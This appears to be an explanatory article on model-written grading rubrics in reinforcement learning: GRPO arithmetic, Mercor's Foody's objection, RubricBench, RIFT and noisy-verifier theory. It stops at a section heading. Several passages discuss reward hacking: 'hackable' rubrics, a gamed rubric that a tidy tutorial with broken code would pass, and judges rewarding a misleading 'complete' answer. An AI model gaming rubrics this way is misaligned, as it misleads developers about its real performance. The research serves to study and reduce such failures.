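# Model-written grading rubrics in reinforcement learning: how their errors affect training, and what AI copilots change

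## Rubrics as rewards, and the claim that a model cannot write its own

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it to improve large language models after the initial training on text. It works best where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Much professional work, such as writing a legal memo, can't be checked this way. For that work, developers now often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular task. A second language model marks each answer against the list, and the marks become the score.

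Paying doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write rubrics is expensive, while a language model can write them for almost nothing. People in the field disagree about whether model-written rubrics are good enough to train on, and a lot of money depends on the answer.

### From marks to a training update

The *policy* is the model being trained. A *trajectory* (or rollout) is one complete attempt at a task, including any searches or other tool calls. The *verifier* is whatever turns a trajectory into a number. It can be a set of unit tests, or a rubric together with a *judge*, the model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

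Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, describe the whole loop. For each prompt their policy, a small open model named Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer with the help of the rubric, and an algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. Then the loop starts again with new prompts. In the plainest version the judge marks every criterion separately. Give criterion k a weight wₖ, and let cₖ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earned:

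r = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

A unit-test reward is the special case of a single criterion with weight 1. (Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole list and asking for one overall rating, which does away with the sum.)

A reward of 0.64 means little by itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Gunjal and colleagues used, compares the answers to one prompt with each other. For answer i in a group of n, it computes an *advantage*:

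Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of the text in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, within limits that keep any single step small.

One of the medical tasks in *Rubrics as Rewards* shows the arithmetic. A 65 kg patient has severe metabolic acidosis (the blood is far too acidic), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The *reference answer*, a trusted solution that the rubric's writer can consult, works out a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 at first, because overcorrection is dangerous. GPT-4o wrote a seven-item rubric from it. Three of the items are that the answer applies the right formula (weight 5), that it recommends about 150 mEq (weight 5), and that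 it explains why the first dose is only partial (weight 4). Suppose that the rubric had only these three, and that the policy produced four answers:

| Answer | Formula (5) | 150 mEq (5) | Reason (4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.36 |
| B: right dose and reason, no formula | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | +0.39 |
| C: applies the formula, gives all 780 mEq | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.39 |
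| D: names no dose, calls for a specialist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.36 |

The mean reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.37. Training pushes the policy towards A, more gently towards B, and away from C and D. The update depends only on differences in reward within the group, so if all four answers had earned the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

### Why developers turned to rubrics

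By 2025, reinforcement learning had made much progress in mathematics and programming by using unit tests and answer keys, whose fixed rules are hard to fool. But fixed rules work only for tasks with a clear answer that a program can recognise, as Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. For other tasks, developers usually used a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. A reward model can cover any subject, but it needs many comparisons and may reward length or formatting instead of substance. It also combines every quality of an answer into one judgment, so a developer cannot easily see or change what it rewards. With a rubric, the developer can read and edit the criteria, and the judge has only small decisions to make.

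Wolfe traces the use of rubrics as rewards to the increasingly detailed instructions that researchers gave to judge models, and to earlier safety training that scored answers against a written list of principles. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 clinician-written criteria. Lists of this kind were mostly used to evaluate models until Gunjal and colleagues used them for training. By the summer of 2026, the legal AI company Harvey had a benchmark of more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 expert-written criteria, according to Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence*. That is about sixty criteria per task, and each took some of a lawyer's time. Developers therefore have a reason to want models to write the criteria, and Wolfe notes that models often do.

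### Foody's objection

Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, flatly denies that this can work at the frontier. Mercor recruits professionals to write tasks and rubrics for AI developers. Foody made the claim in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk at an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia held in San Francisco in about the last week of July 2026. That date is an estimate based on the opening remarks, *Own Your Intelligence*, in which Sonya Huang said that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had led a campaign for open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) "just last week". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Jensen Huang shared an open letter on the subject on Friday 24 July.

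An audience member asked whether models could help scale up rubric writing, since experts are the bottleneck. Foody said that an AI copilot, which works with the expert on the task and its verifier, makes the job "a lot more efficient" because the expert can use it to find out what happened in a trajectory and where the attempt went wrong. But he said a developer who wants to improve Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, cannot rely on Fable to write the criteria for its own mistakes. Fable might get "half of them right and half wrong", and Foody called that much noise "unworkable from a training standpoint".

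Foody's reason was that measuring work beyond a model's abilities "almost definitionally" takes something more capable than the model. Asking a model to judge its own slide deck is like asking people to grade their own homework. The comparison is good because a student who believed a wrong answer while writing it will probably still believe it while marking it. Similarly, a model that overlooks a liability clause when it drafts a memo is likely to overlook it again when it lists what a memo should contain. The rubric and the answer then have the same gap, and grading against the rubric, however carefully, will not reveal it.

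But the definition supports Foody's claim less than he suggests. Foody also said that a model learns best from tasks that it fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in sixteen. This makes sense with GRPO, because sixteen equal failures leave nothing to compare. On such tasks the model can already produce good answers, and the verifier's job is to pick them out. Recognising a good answer may be easier than producing one, particularly for a rubric writer that has a reference answer or can compare sixteen attempts side by side. This has to be tested by experiment, because the definition doesn't settle it.

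Foody allows exceptions. In mathematics the model can learn from whether it got the right answer, and some programming tasks are exceptions too. In cyber defence one agent can attack a system while another defends it, so verifiers need fewer people, though people still help to make the system realistic. Finally, a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. Foody's example was any model worse than Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

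The exception for weaker models covers many cases. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so their results, which favour rubrics over a judge's rating alone, do not contradict Foody. The exception arguably covered most of Foody's listeners too. They had come to hear how to train their own open models, and a company doing that can usually have a stronger closed model write the criteria, if the terms of service permit it. Read strictly, the objection applies only to the few developers whose own model is as strong as any available.

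### What Mercor sells

Foody's company, Mercor, depends on expert-written tasks. In the talk, Foody said a task costs from $50 to $10,000 and that certain frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 a month. Ten hours of a specialist's time at $150 an hour comes to $1,500 before any margin. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported in July that Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. In November, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced $750 million of new investment at a $20 billion valuation and described a network of more than five million experts. Epoch AI, a research group independent of Mercor, classes the company as a traditional data provider in its survey of companies that build training environments.

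The audience was about 80 founders and AI leaders from companies in Sequoia's portfolio. They were possible customers, and Foody advised them that working with a partner brings economies of scale. The claim could be convenient for Mercor and still true, and Foody had made a version of it a year earlier, when *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (Foody, 2025) named the building of evaluations as the main barrier to applying AI agents across the economy. Foody's objection concerns who makes the final decision on the criteria, and Mercor does use models in its own work. Foody said in the talk that they play a giant role in filling the simulated offices where agents practise, and in creating tasks alongside the experts.

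Still, a seller's claim needs evidence, and Foody gave none in the talk for "half". He mentioned the figure in passing, qualified it with "might", and did not say what makes a criterion wrong or who had counted. He did describe one training run, in which Mercor trained GLM 4.7, another open-weight model, on 1,800 tasks from its APEX Agents set with about $500,000 of computing. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The large gain suggests that expert-made tasks are good training material, but it cannot show that model-written rubrics would have failed, because Foody described no second run that used them. Mercor could probably test this better than almost anyone, since Foody says its experts put in 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

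### Wrong criteria, missing criteria and wrong marks

A *criterion error* is a rubric item that is wrong, unnecessary or badly specified, however carefully the judge applies it. If GPT-4o had asked for 780 mEq as the first dose, that would have been a dangerous criterion error. A milder one appears in the science data that Gunjal and colleagues released, where a question asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The model that wrote the rubric copied the word into a criterion of weight 4, so an answer that objected to the term instead of explaining it could lose those marks.

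An *omission* is a requirement that the rubric should contain but does not. The three-item bicarbonate rubric omits a penalty for a hazardous dose. Answer C would give the patient the entire 780 mEq at once, which the reference answer warns against, while D gives nothing and calls for help. Yet C gets the higher reward, and the update lowers D's probability more than C's. GPT-4o's full rubric does include a penalty for this, deducting a point from an answer that gives the full amount without mentioning the risk.

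In a *grading error*, the criterion is sound but the judge applies it incorrectly. For example, a judge might fail an answer that recommends two doses of 75 mEq within the four hours because it was looking for the number 150. Wolfe lists several known weaknesses of judge models, including bias toward long answers and their own answers, and difficulty grading questions they could not answer themselves. Expert-written rubrics are also subject to grading errors, since a model still applies them. Mercor itself checks the scores on a sample of trajectories before relying on a rubric.

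Grading errors and badly specified criteria can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a criterion asks for "adequate detail" and the judge scores it inconsistently, the vague wording is the cause, even though the judge seems to be at fault. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because a better judge will correct grading errors but will also apply a wrong criterion more faithfully.

### What "half wrong" leaves open

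Foody's answer mixed questions that need separate evidence. One is how many of a model's criteria are wrong, which specialists can measure by reading the criteria and marking the bad ones. The result will depend on the model, the subject and whether the model had a reference answer. It won't account for missing criteria, so a model that wrote three faultless criteria for a task that needed ten would score 100%.

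That much error may or may not ruin training, depending on what the faulty criteria reward. Suppose someone added three criteria about the answer's layout to the bicarbonate rubric, with the same weights as the first three. Half the rubric would then be worthless, but good answers would still tend to outscore bad ones as long as layout was unrelated to medical quality. If the three added criteria instead rewarded the full 780 mEq dose, half the rubric would again be wrong, but the added criteria would work against the sound ones and could cancel them out. The reward would then no longer favor the safe dose.

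The copilot raises a different issue, because it can save experts time without making their rubrics more accurate. Foody claimed that it saves experts effort, but gave no figure for that either. An expert who understands a long trajectory sooner may notice mistakes they would otherwise have missed, but a tired expert may accept any plausible criterion the copilot proposes and finish just as fast. Since timing the experts doesn't distinguish these cases, someone else has to check the rubrics.

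## What goes wrong in the criteria that models write

Several research groups measured the quality of model-written criteria in 2026. In *RubricBench*, the most direct of these tests, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a judge choose the better of two answers with no rubric, then with a rubric it had written itself, and then with one written by human experts. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the rubric. Most of the team works at City University of Hong Kong or Tencent, so this evidence comes from outside the industry that sells expert-written data.

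### The same judge with three rubrics

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer that people preferred. The researchers took the pairs from existing datasets and kept only difficult ones. In some, the instruction had several requirements, not all of them stated. In others, the worse answer looked better, for example because it was at least one and a half times as long or sounded more confident. The researchers also kept pairs on which judge models made two or more kinds of reasoning error.

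Nine annotators, including practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science, then wrote the expert rubrics. They saw only the instruction, not the answers, so they could not shape a criterion to suit the answer they liked. Two people drafted each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer kept only what they agreed on. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label.

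| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would score 50%. Every model judged better with a rubric it had written itself, but the gain was only about two to four points, except for DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. The expert rubric added another 22 to 28 points. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 13 points higher with the expert rubric than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own.

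To check whether these figures reflect bad criteria or decent criteria applied badly, the researchers had two people grade 100 of the pairs. The people were right 92% of the time with the expert rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. Switching rubrics therefore changed accuracy by about 30 points for both the people and Gemini, compared with 7 to 9 points for switching graders.

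Even with expert rubrics, the judges picked the wrong answer in 15 to 27% of pairs. Some of those pairs may have no clear winner, but in others the judge plainly failed to apply the rubric. One expert rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer supplied only a patch, but preferred it anyway because its diagnosis was better. Another rubric required a screenplay that named a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that both answers failed on the quarterback, then chose the one that met four of the five items. A weighted sum has the same weakness, because enough minor points can make up for an essential failure.

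Extra compute did not improve the rubrics that models wrote. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57%. Rounds of revision also changed little. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two expert criteria picked at random, and 85.3% with up to eight. If the models had sometimes written the right criteria, larger samples should have included some of them, so the models seem to have kept omitting the same criteria.

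### How much of a model's rubric is wrong

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also used a model to check each criterion generated by five published rubric-writing methods against the experts' list. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria had no match, and the methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. At face value, these results are worse than Foody's "half right and half wrong".

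But an unmatched criterion need not be false. The matching rule was strict: two criteria counted as the same only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Suppose that an expert's rubric for a walking tour for elderly people requires rest breaks, and a model's rubric asks whether the tour suits people with limited mobility. The model's item is vaguer and would not match, yet few people would call it wrong. Length matters too. One method, OpenRubric, wrote about 15 criteria per task. Had it found five expert criteria with one item each, two thirds of its list would still have been left over. (Length isn't the whole explanation, since a method that wrote only 4.4 criteria per task still had 54% unmatched.)

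A different measurement in the same paper gives a much lower figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the expert-written ones in the lowest class, which is for invented or irrelevant requirements. A model may rate criteria that another model would write too leniently, so 18% could be an underestimate. Foody's figure of half falls in the wide range between the two measurements, but neither confirms it.

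The count also depends on what qualifies as a match. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested several rubric generators on three sets of financial research tasks. The existing generators named 47% to 95% of what the experts had checked. But when a match also required the expert's value, such as the correct figure, the best of them covered 32.5% to 46.4%. In the bicarbonate task, this is the difference between "recommends a suitable first dose" and "recommends about 150 mEq". The vaguer criterion is correct but leaves the judge to work out the dose. Naming the right topics was not enough to rank answers as the experts did. Qworld was one of the generators that named the most expert criteria, but its rankings agreed least with theirs.

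The RubricBench percentages also depend on its selection of hard pairs. Models would score higher on an ordinary sample, because even a poor rubric seldom ranks the worse answer first when the other is obviously better. Hard pairs still matter for training, because on the tasks that Foody favours, the reward has to distinguish a rare good answer from the rest.

The models in the study are also older than those of late 2026, and newer results only partly address this. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Handshake AI, which supplies expert-made training data, retested several generators in October. With GPT-5.1 writing the rubrics, three methods reached 58.7% to 59.8% on the RubricBench pairs. These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, because the retest used a more lenient measure that left out pairs whose scores were close.

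Tkachenko and colleagues also scored eight models' answers to professional, medical and consumer tasks, once with a generated rubric and once with an expert one. They compared the two rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best method of generating rubrics averaged 0.43, which means, very roughly, that the two rubrics would put a pair of answers in the same order two times out of three. The generator had seen sample answers and, for some tasks, an expert's reasoning. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, though, so these results don't show how well a model like Fable 5.2 writes rubrics. In RubricBench, newer models wrote somewhat better rubrics than GPT-4o-mini, but they gained just as much as it did from using the experts' rubrics instead of their own.

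A bad rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with simple model-written rubrics.

### Needless demands and unstated requirements

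One RubricBench task shows how a model's rubric can reverse a verdict. The user wants Java code that converts SQL queries, which work on tables, into queries for MongoDB, which stores documents, and wants it "to handle all the cases". That isn't realistic, because the two systems differ too much. The three items in the experts' rubric require the answer to state that covering every case is unrealistic, specify which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and include working code for the ones it supports.

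The model's rubric required particular tools, such as the JSqlParser library, and a particular way of organising the code. It also treated "all the cases" as a literal requirement. One answer presented a partial converter as complete. The other said that the full task was infeasible and offered code for a limited set of queries. Using the model's rubric, the judge accepted the misleading answer and rejected the honest one as incomplete.

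This rubric has three faults. It is needlessly rigid in requiring JSqlParser, which the user never asked for. That requirement probably did not cause the error, though, because the misleading answer worked by matching text patterns and presumably didn't use the library either. The completeness item caused the error, because only the honest answer included an admission that it was incomplete. The model also left out an item rewarding this admission, which would have counteracted the error.

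Such rigidity is fairly common. Haiku rated 12.8% of model-written criteria as extremely rigid, meaning that they required exact wording, formats or keywords, against 7.7% of the experts' criteria. The experts also matched strictness to importance more closely, with a correlation of 0.31 between the two, against 0.13 for the models. The SQL rubric's flaws fit this pattern, since it had firm rules about tools and none about honesty.

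Unstated requirements are harder for a model to list because it cannot copy them from the prompt. An explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon, even if the user doesn't ask for that. To think of this criterion, the rubric writer has to imagine the reader and how an answer might fail them. The models did worst when the unstated requirement was to refuse. When one user requested fetishistic writing about a real celebrity, the experts' rubric required a refusal, but the model's checked for the lurid details the user wanted.

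The experts' judgement is sometimes debatable too. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to ask for the rate and to avoid any calculation based on a guess. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Many users would welcome an answer that asked for the rate and also gave a worked example at 3%, but the experts' rubric would penalise it.

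### Vague prompts produce vague criteria

Sometimes the problem starts with the prompt. The Amazon paper *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt such as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that no list could cover them. A model asked to write a rubric for such a prompt tends to fall back on criteria that could suit almost any answer.

Some criteria contain the knowledge needed for grading, while others require the judge to supply it. The judge can apply "Explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding" by checking whether the response gives that explanation, but for "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation" it has to determine what is accurate. Four judge models graded both kinds, and each agreed more closely with a reference judge on the self-contained criteria. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance,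 averaged 0.72 for these and 0.61 for the others. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 59 criteria were of the second kind.

Narrowing the prompt can create a different problem. In one case, a user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model rewrote the question to ask for the upper limit of the normal range "according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline". It then wrote six criteria, including one that required the figure 916 ng/dL and another that required the answer to attribute it to the guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the rubric was useless for training. The society did publish a guideline on testosterone therapy in 2018, but nothing in the user's question pointed to it.

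The researchers then gave the rewriting model some key points from stronger models' answers. This time it wrote a scenario about an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL, and 10 of the 13 resulting criteria separated the four answers. One required the answer to consider natural causes, and another required it to consider testosterone from outside the body. The same model wrote more useful criteria once the question had a definite answer, but a criterion that separates answers may still favour the wrong ones. The change also replaced the original question with a different one, which is acceptable to a developer who only needs training tasks but doesn't produce a better rubric for what the user asked.

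### Eight kinds of faulty rubric, including experts' own

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults in rubrics. Most of the researchers work at Snorkel AI, which sells training data. They took 85 rubrics from two expert-written collections and three model-written ones. Three experts criticised these over four rounds, grouping their complaints until no new kinds appeared. The table lists each type of fault with the paper's own example and the share of rubrics that had the fault.

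| Fault | Example | Expert-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Summary of a study: 10 points if "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Article summary: a single 10-point item for clarity, accuracy, coverage, brevity and interest | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Totals for 30 invoices: 10 points if correct, with no answer key | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Haiku about winter: must have five academic citations | 63.2% | 20.0% |
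| Missing criteria | 200-word email with a subject line: points only for tone and grammar | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | Recommendation: at least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low signal | A bare SQL query: points for helpfulness and tone | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Redundant | Essay: separate points for clear writing, clear prose and easy reading | 26.3% | 23.3% |

In the terms used earlier, missing criteria are omissions, and most of the other problems are criterion errors. Subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded criteria also lead to grading errors. A low-signal rubric may fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones even if nothing in it is false.

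The expert-written rubrics did worse on two important rows. Nearly two thirds had a misaligned or rigid item, compared with a fifth of the model-written ones, and they were also more likely to miss a requirement. This seems to contradict RubricBench, where the models' criteria were more rigid. The difference may come from how each group counted. Qi and colleagues labelled whole rubrics, so a long rubric had more chances to contain a rigid item, and one of the expert collections averaged 1,059 words per rubric, while the model-written collections averaged between 68 and 145. The collections also covered different tasks, whereas RubricBench compared both kinds of rubric on the same tasks. The sample was small too, as the percentages are consistent with 19 expert-written and 30 model-written rubrics. Annotators agreed least on the "misaligned or rigid" label, though they still agreed 80% of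 the time.

The taxonomy also differs between versions. The April 2026 version lists the eight types above, but its annotator instructions still mention a "Self-Contradictory" type that is not on the list. Another version includes miscalibrated weighting, in which minor criteria get weight that should go to essential ones.

Other researchers have also found faults in experts' work. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry tasks of one professional benchmark because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that expert-written answers in HealthBench did not score highly on that benchmark's own physician-written rubrics. Either the answers were inadequate or the rubrics required things that a competent doctor would leave out. So when a model's rubric differs from an expert's, the expert's may be the one that is wrong.

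### Consistent graders that disagree with people

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether criteria that a model applies consistently are also sound, using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote scoring criteria for four collections of text that people had already scored. Two collections contained conversations or replies to instructions, one contained news summaries, and one, SumPubMed, contained summaries of biomedical papers. Each model then scored texts by its own criteria, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

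In most cases, 70% to 90% of a model's scores stayed the same when the examples were added, but agreement between models depended on the subject. When other models applied Llama's criteria to conversations, their scores agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.73 to 0.81 (1 is perfect). On biomedical summaries, reliability fell below 0.2 for every one of Llama's criteria, including accuracy and completeness. Siro and colleagues say each model has its own "evaluation dialect".

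The comparison with people followed the same pattern, though here the models applied human-written criteria. Their scores correlated with people's at about 0.8 on one of the conversation sets, but at no more than 0.3 on the biomedical summaries. Since people wrote the criteria, poor model-written criteria cannot explain the drop. The models probably lacked the knowledge to tell whether a biomedical summary was accurate. They were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer models have more knowledge. The criteria were also broad qualities, such as coherence, rather than the specific items of a training rubric.

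A judge can grade specific criteria very consistently. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a study of coding tasks, GPT-5 graded each criterion five times. Its marks varied on only 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. But a judge can also grade a wrong criterion the same way every time. A developer who checks only for consistency will miss that error, and it will recur whenever the task comes up.

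### When the answer and the rubric share a gap

In Foody's homework comparison, the rubric misses whatever the answer missed, and average error rates don't measure this overlap. Suppose a policy's answers miss some requirement on 30% of tasks, and the rubrics it writes miss the same requirement on 30% of tasks. If the two errors are unrelated, both happen on 9% of tasks, and the rubric catches 70% of the faulty answers. If they always happen together, the rubric catches none of them. A study that counted missing criteria would report 30% in both cases.

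RubricBench's safety pairs offer indirect evidence of this overlap, since the answers came from existing datasets and not from the models that wrote the rubrics. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the right answer in 33.8% of these pairs, well below chance, so it regularly preferred the answer that should have been a refusal. With a rubric it wrote itself, it scored 31.3%, although the same method raised its accuracy over the whole benchmark by 19 points. With the experts' rubric, it scored 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics also helped it little on these pairs. Both models' criteria apparently reflected the same preference that had misled them without a rubric. There were only about 80 safety pairs, and the researchers had selected them for difficulty, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

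The 95% also shows that DeepSeek could recognise a proper refusal when told to look for one, but it had not thought to require one. Qi and colleagues describe a similar case with a rubric for helping a user save contacts from a file to a database. The rubric rewarded step-by-step guidance and a beginner-friendly style but never required working code. A model asked to look for faults said the rubric was not easy to game. When the researchers told it to imagine someone trying to game the rubric, it described a long, tidy tutorial with subtly broken code and changed its answer.

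Better questions can only bring out knowledge that a model has but isn't using. For the biomedical summaries and the missing values in finance, the model more likely lacks the knowledge, so the rubric writer needs outside information, such as a reference answer.

A different model could also write the rubric, but this helps only where its blind spots differ from the policy's. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn that criteria which models both write and judge may contain correlated errors. In their experiments, one Qwen model wrote the rubrics and graded the answers of the policy, a smaller Qwen model. A model from another company might overlook different things, but every model in RubricBench, whichever company made it, was at least 22 points less accurate with model-written rubrics than with the experts' rubrics.

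## How a wrong criterion changes the training update

A wrong criterion can distort every update that includes its task, or it can have no effect. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the effect depends on which of those answers gain from the mistake. The calculation is simplest for a pass/fail verifier, and much the same reasoning applies to a rubric with many criteria.

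### The gap between good and bad answers

Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that a fraction p of the policy's answers are currently bad. The verifier passes good answers at some true-positive rate (TPR) and bad answers at some false-positive rate (FPR). An answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, sum up the verifier's quality with Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

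J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that passes good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that passes bad answers more often has a negative J.

In a large group of answers, the mean reward is

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − Jp

and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). To get the expected advantage of each kind of answer, subtract q from its average reward and divide by σ:

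good answers: (TPR − q) / σ = Jp / σ

bad answers: (FPR − q) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ

The gap between the expected advantages of good and bad answers is J/σ. If half the answers are bad and the verifier passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, J (the difference between the two pass rates) is 0.6 and σ (the standard deviation of the reward) is 0.49. A good answer then has an expected advantage of +0.61 and a bad one −0.61, a gap of 1.22. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.

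*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derived the same expression separately. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, explains why only the difference between the two rates appears in the numerator. Any reward that good and bad answers receive equally often also raises the group's mean, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts that mean.

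Because of the denominator, false positives shrink the gap more than false negatives do on hard tasks. On the hardest tasks that Foody recommends, one answer in sixteen is good, and a perfect verifier gives a gap of 4.13. If the verifier wrongly fails a tenth of the good answers, the gap shrinks only to 3.91. If it instead wrongly passes a tenth of the bad answers, the gap shrinks to 2.48, although J is 0.9 in both cases. Bad answers are so common on these tasks that this error rate makes them 60% of the passes.

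### Learning, drift and learning the wrong thing

Rad and colleagues use the gap to work out how the share of bad answers changes during training. Let z be the logarithm of the odds of a bad answer, log(p/(1 − p)). A bad answer with advantage A moves z in proportion to A(1 − p), and a good one moves it in proportion to −Ap. Since bad answers turn up with probability p and good ones with probability 1 − p, the average push on z is p(1 − p) times the bad answers' expected advantage minus the good answers', which comes to −p(1 − p)J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

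dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and t counts training steps.

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy produces both kinds of answer, so the sign of J determines whether the share of bad answers rises or falls. When J is above 0, the share falls towards zero and the policy learns. When J is 0, the share only drifts randomly because of sampling. When J is below 0, the share rises towards one, and more training makes the policy worse.

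Rad and colleagues summarise the favourable case as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow training but don't change where the policy ends up. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If the false positive and false negative rates are equal, the number of steps exactly doubles when half the answers are good, but when only a tenth are good, the errors also inflate σ and training runs at about a third of its normal speed.

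If p is 1, nothing changes, because the policy never produces a good answer to reinforce. Even with a perfect verifier, hard tasks are slow to learn from. Learning is fastest when the policy succeeds half the time, and about nine times slower on a task it solves once in sixteen tries.

### A test with deliberately corrupted marks

To check the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. The model wrote eight programs for each problem. The researchers treated the test results as correct and flipped some of them at random before computing the update. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, then measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first try. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

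| J | Bad programs passed | Good programs failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The boundary was at J = 0, as the theory predicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when it was 0, and collapsed when it was slightly negative. A verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved accuracy because it never passed an incorrect one.

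However, the collapse was much steeper than the formula implies. At the starting accuracy, the gap for a J of −0.1 is only about a fifteenth of the gap for a perfect verifier, yet the model lost more accuracy than it gained with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest a partial reason. A failing model may write longer programs, and the training software gave zero to any that exceeded the length limit. Some correct programs would then have received zero too, which would have pushed J further below zero.

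The experiment also does not prove the "rate, not fate" claim that errors slow learning without changing the final result. After 1,410 steps, the runs with errors were still behind the clean run, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell whether those runs would have caught up.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 ended differently, and false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, a faster finish when there are no false negatives. The size of σ is a likelier reason. When about one program in eight is correct, the gap is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. (With only eight programs in a group the difference is smaller, since most groups in the false-negative setting contain no pass at all and teach nothing.)

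### Ten criteria, five of them wrong

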